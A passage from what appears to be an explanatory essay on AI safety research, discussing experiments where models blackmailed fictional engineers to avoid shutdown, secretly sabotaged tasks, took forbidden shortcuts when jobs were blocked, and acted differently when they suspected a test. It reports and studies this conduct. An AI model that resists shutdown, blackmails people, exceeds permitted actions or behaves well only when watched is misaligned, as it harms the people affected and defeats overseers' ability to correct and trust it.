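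### Acting a part, or behaving for the examiner

Many of these scenarios read like thrillers, and a model trained on human writing may be continuing the story. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of Anthropic's work on the blackmail problem, suggests that this explains much of the behaviour. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of its usual character. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

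So the blackmail is weak evidence that Claude wanted to survive, and better evidence that a model can do harm while playing a part. Calling it role-play is reassuring only as long as the setting is fictional, and Mythos 5 acted on real people while treating them as characters in an exercise.

A prompt can also push a model towards misbehaviour, as when the chatbot in Geoffrey Hinton's story was told to pursue its goal at all costs. *Instrumental Choices* avoids such prompts, which may partly explain why its rates are so low. When the researchers repeated the blocked jobs with the two Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy cut this to 4, as did adding an approved way to report that the job was stuck. A data centre operator could easily provide both.

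The opposite worry is that a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. But recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In the sabotage experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8.

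This makes it hard to tell whether newer models are better. On the original test, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone, but Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on similar scenarios. It had done the same with Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever blackmailed anyone on the test but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. They had more success when they taught Claude to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, a task that looks nothing like the test.

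The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 also did much better in the security exercises. However, they wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their behaviour far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better goals and how much from spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its attacks may not show what it would do to a real target.

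### From today's models to a superintelligence

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The first is that some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that some future systems will probably do so too, unless developers do a lot to prevent it. The third is that some of those future systems will probably resist even when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. Experiments support the first claim and make the second more plausible, but the third is about a much more extreme act, and a model that would blackmail a fictional engineer might not be willing to kill everyone who could shut it down.

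Good behaviour is just as hard to extrapolate, because a model may leave something alone by choice or because it can't take it. When Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra held back in the security exercises, they mostly gave the reason that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but that record looks less reassuring if it held back because an attack was too difficult. In the valley, an AI that stays out of the dam's control room because it can't open the door will walk in once it learns how, while one that stays out because it has no right to run the dam might not.

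Today's systems show that an AI can do things its prompt didn't ask for, and that it can harm people without disliking them. They also show that not every capable model takes whatever would help, since some of the strongest models in these studies reported that they were stuck and stopped.

The experiments provide much less evidence about how much an AI would want. Nearly all the tasks have an end, such as a passed test, a submitted report or a correct label, and a model that cheats to reach it has no further use for what it took. The resource argument is about goals that more resources would always help achieve. Nobody has yet given a model such a goal for years, with real land and electricity within reach and the ability to seize them, and trying it would be reckless. A superintelligence could probably also tell a simulated dam from a real one, in which case its good behaviour in a simulation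 would be weaker evidence than GPT-5.5's.
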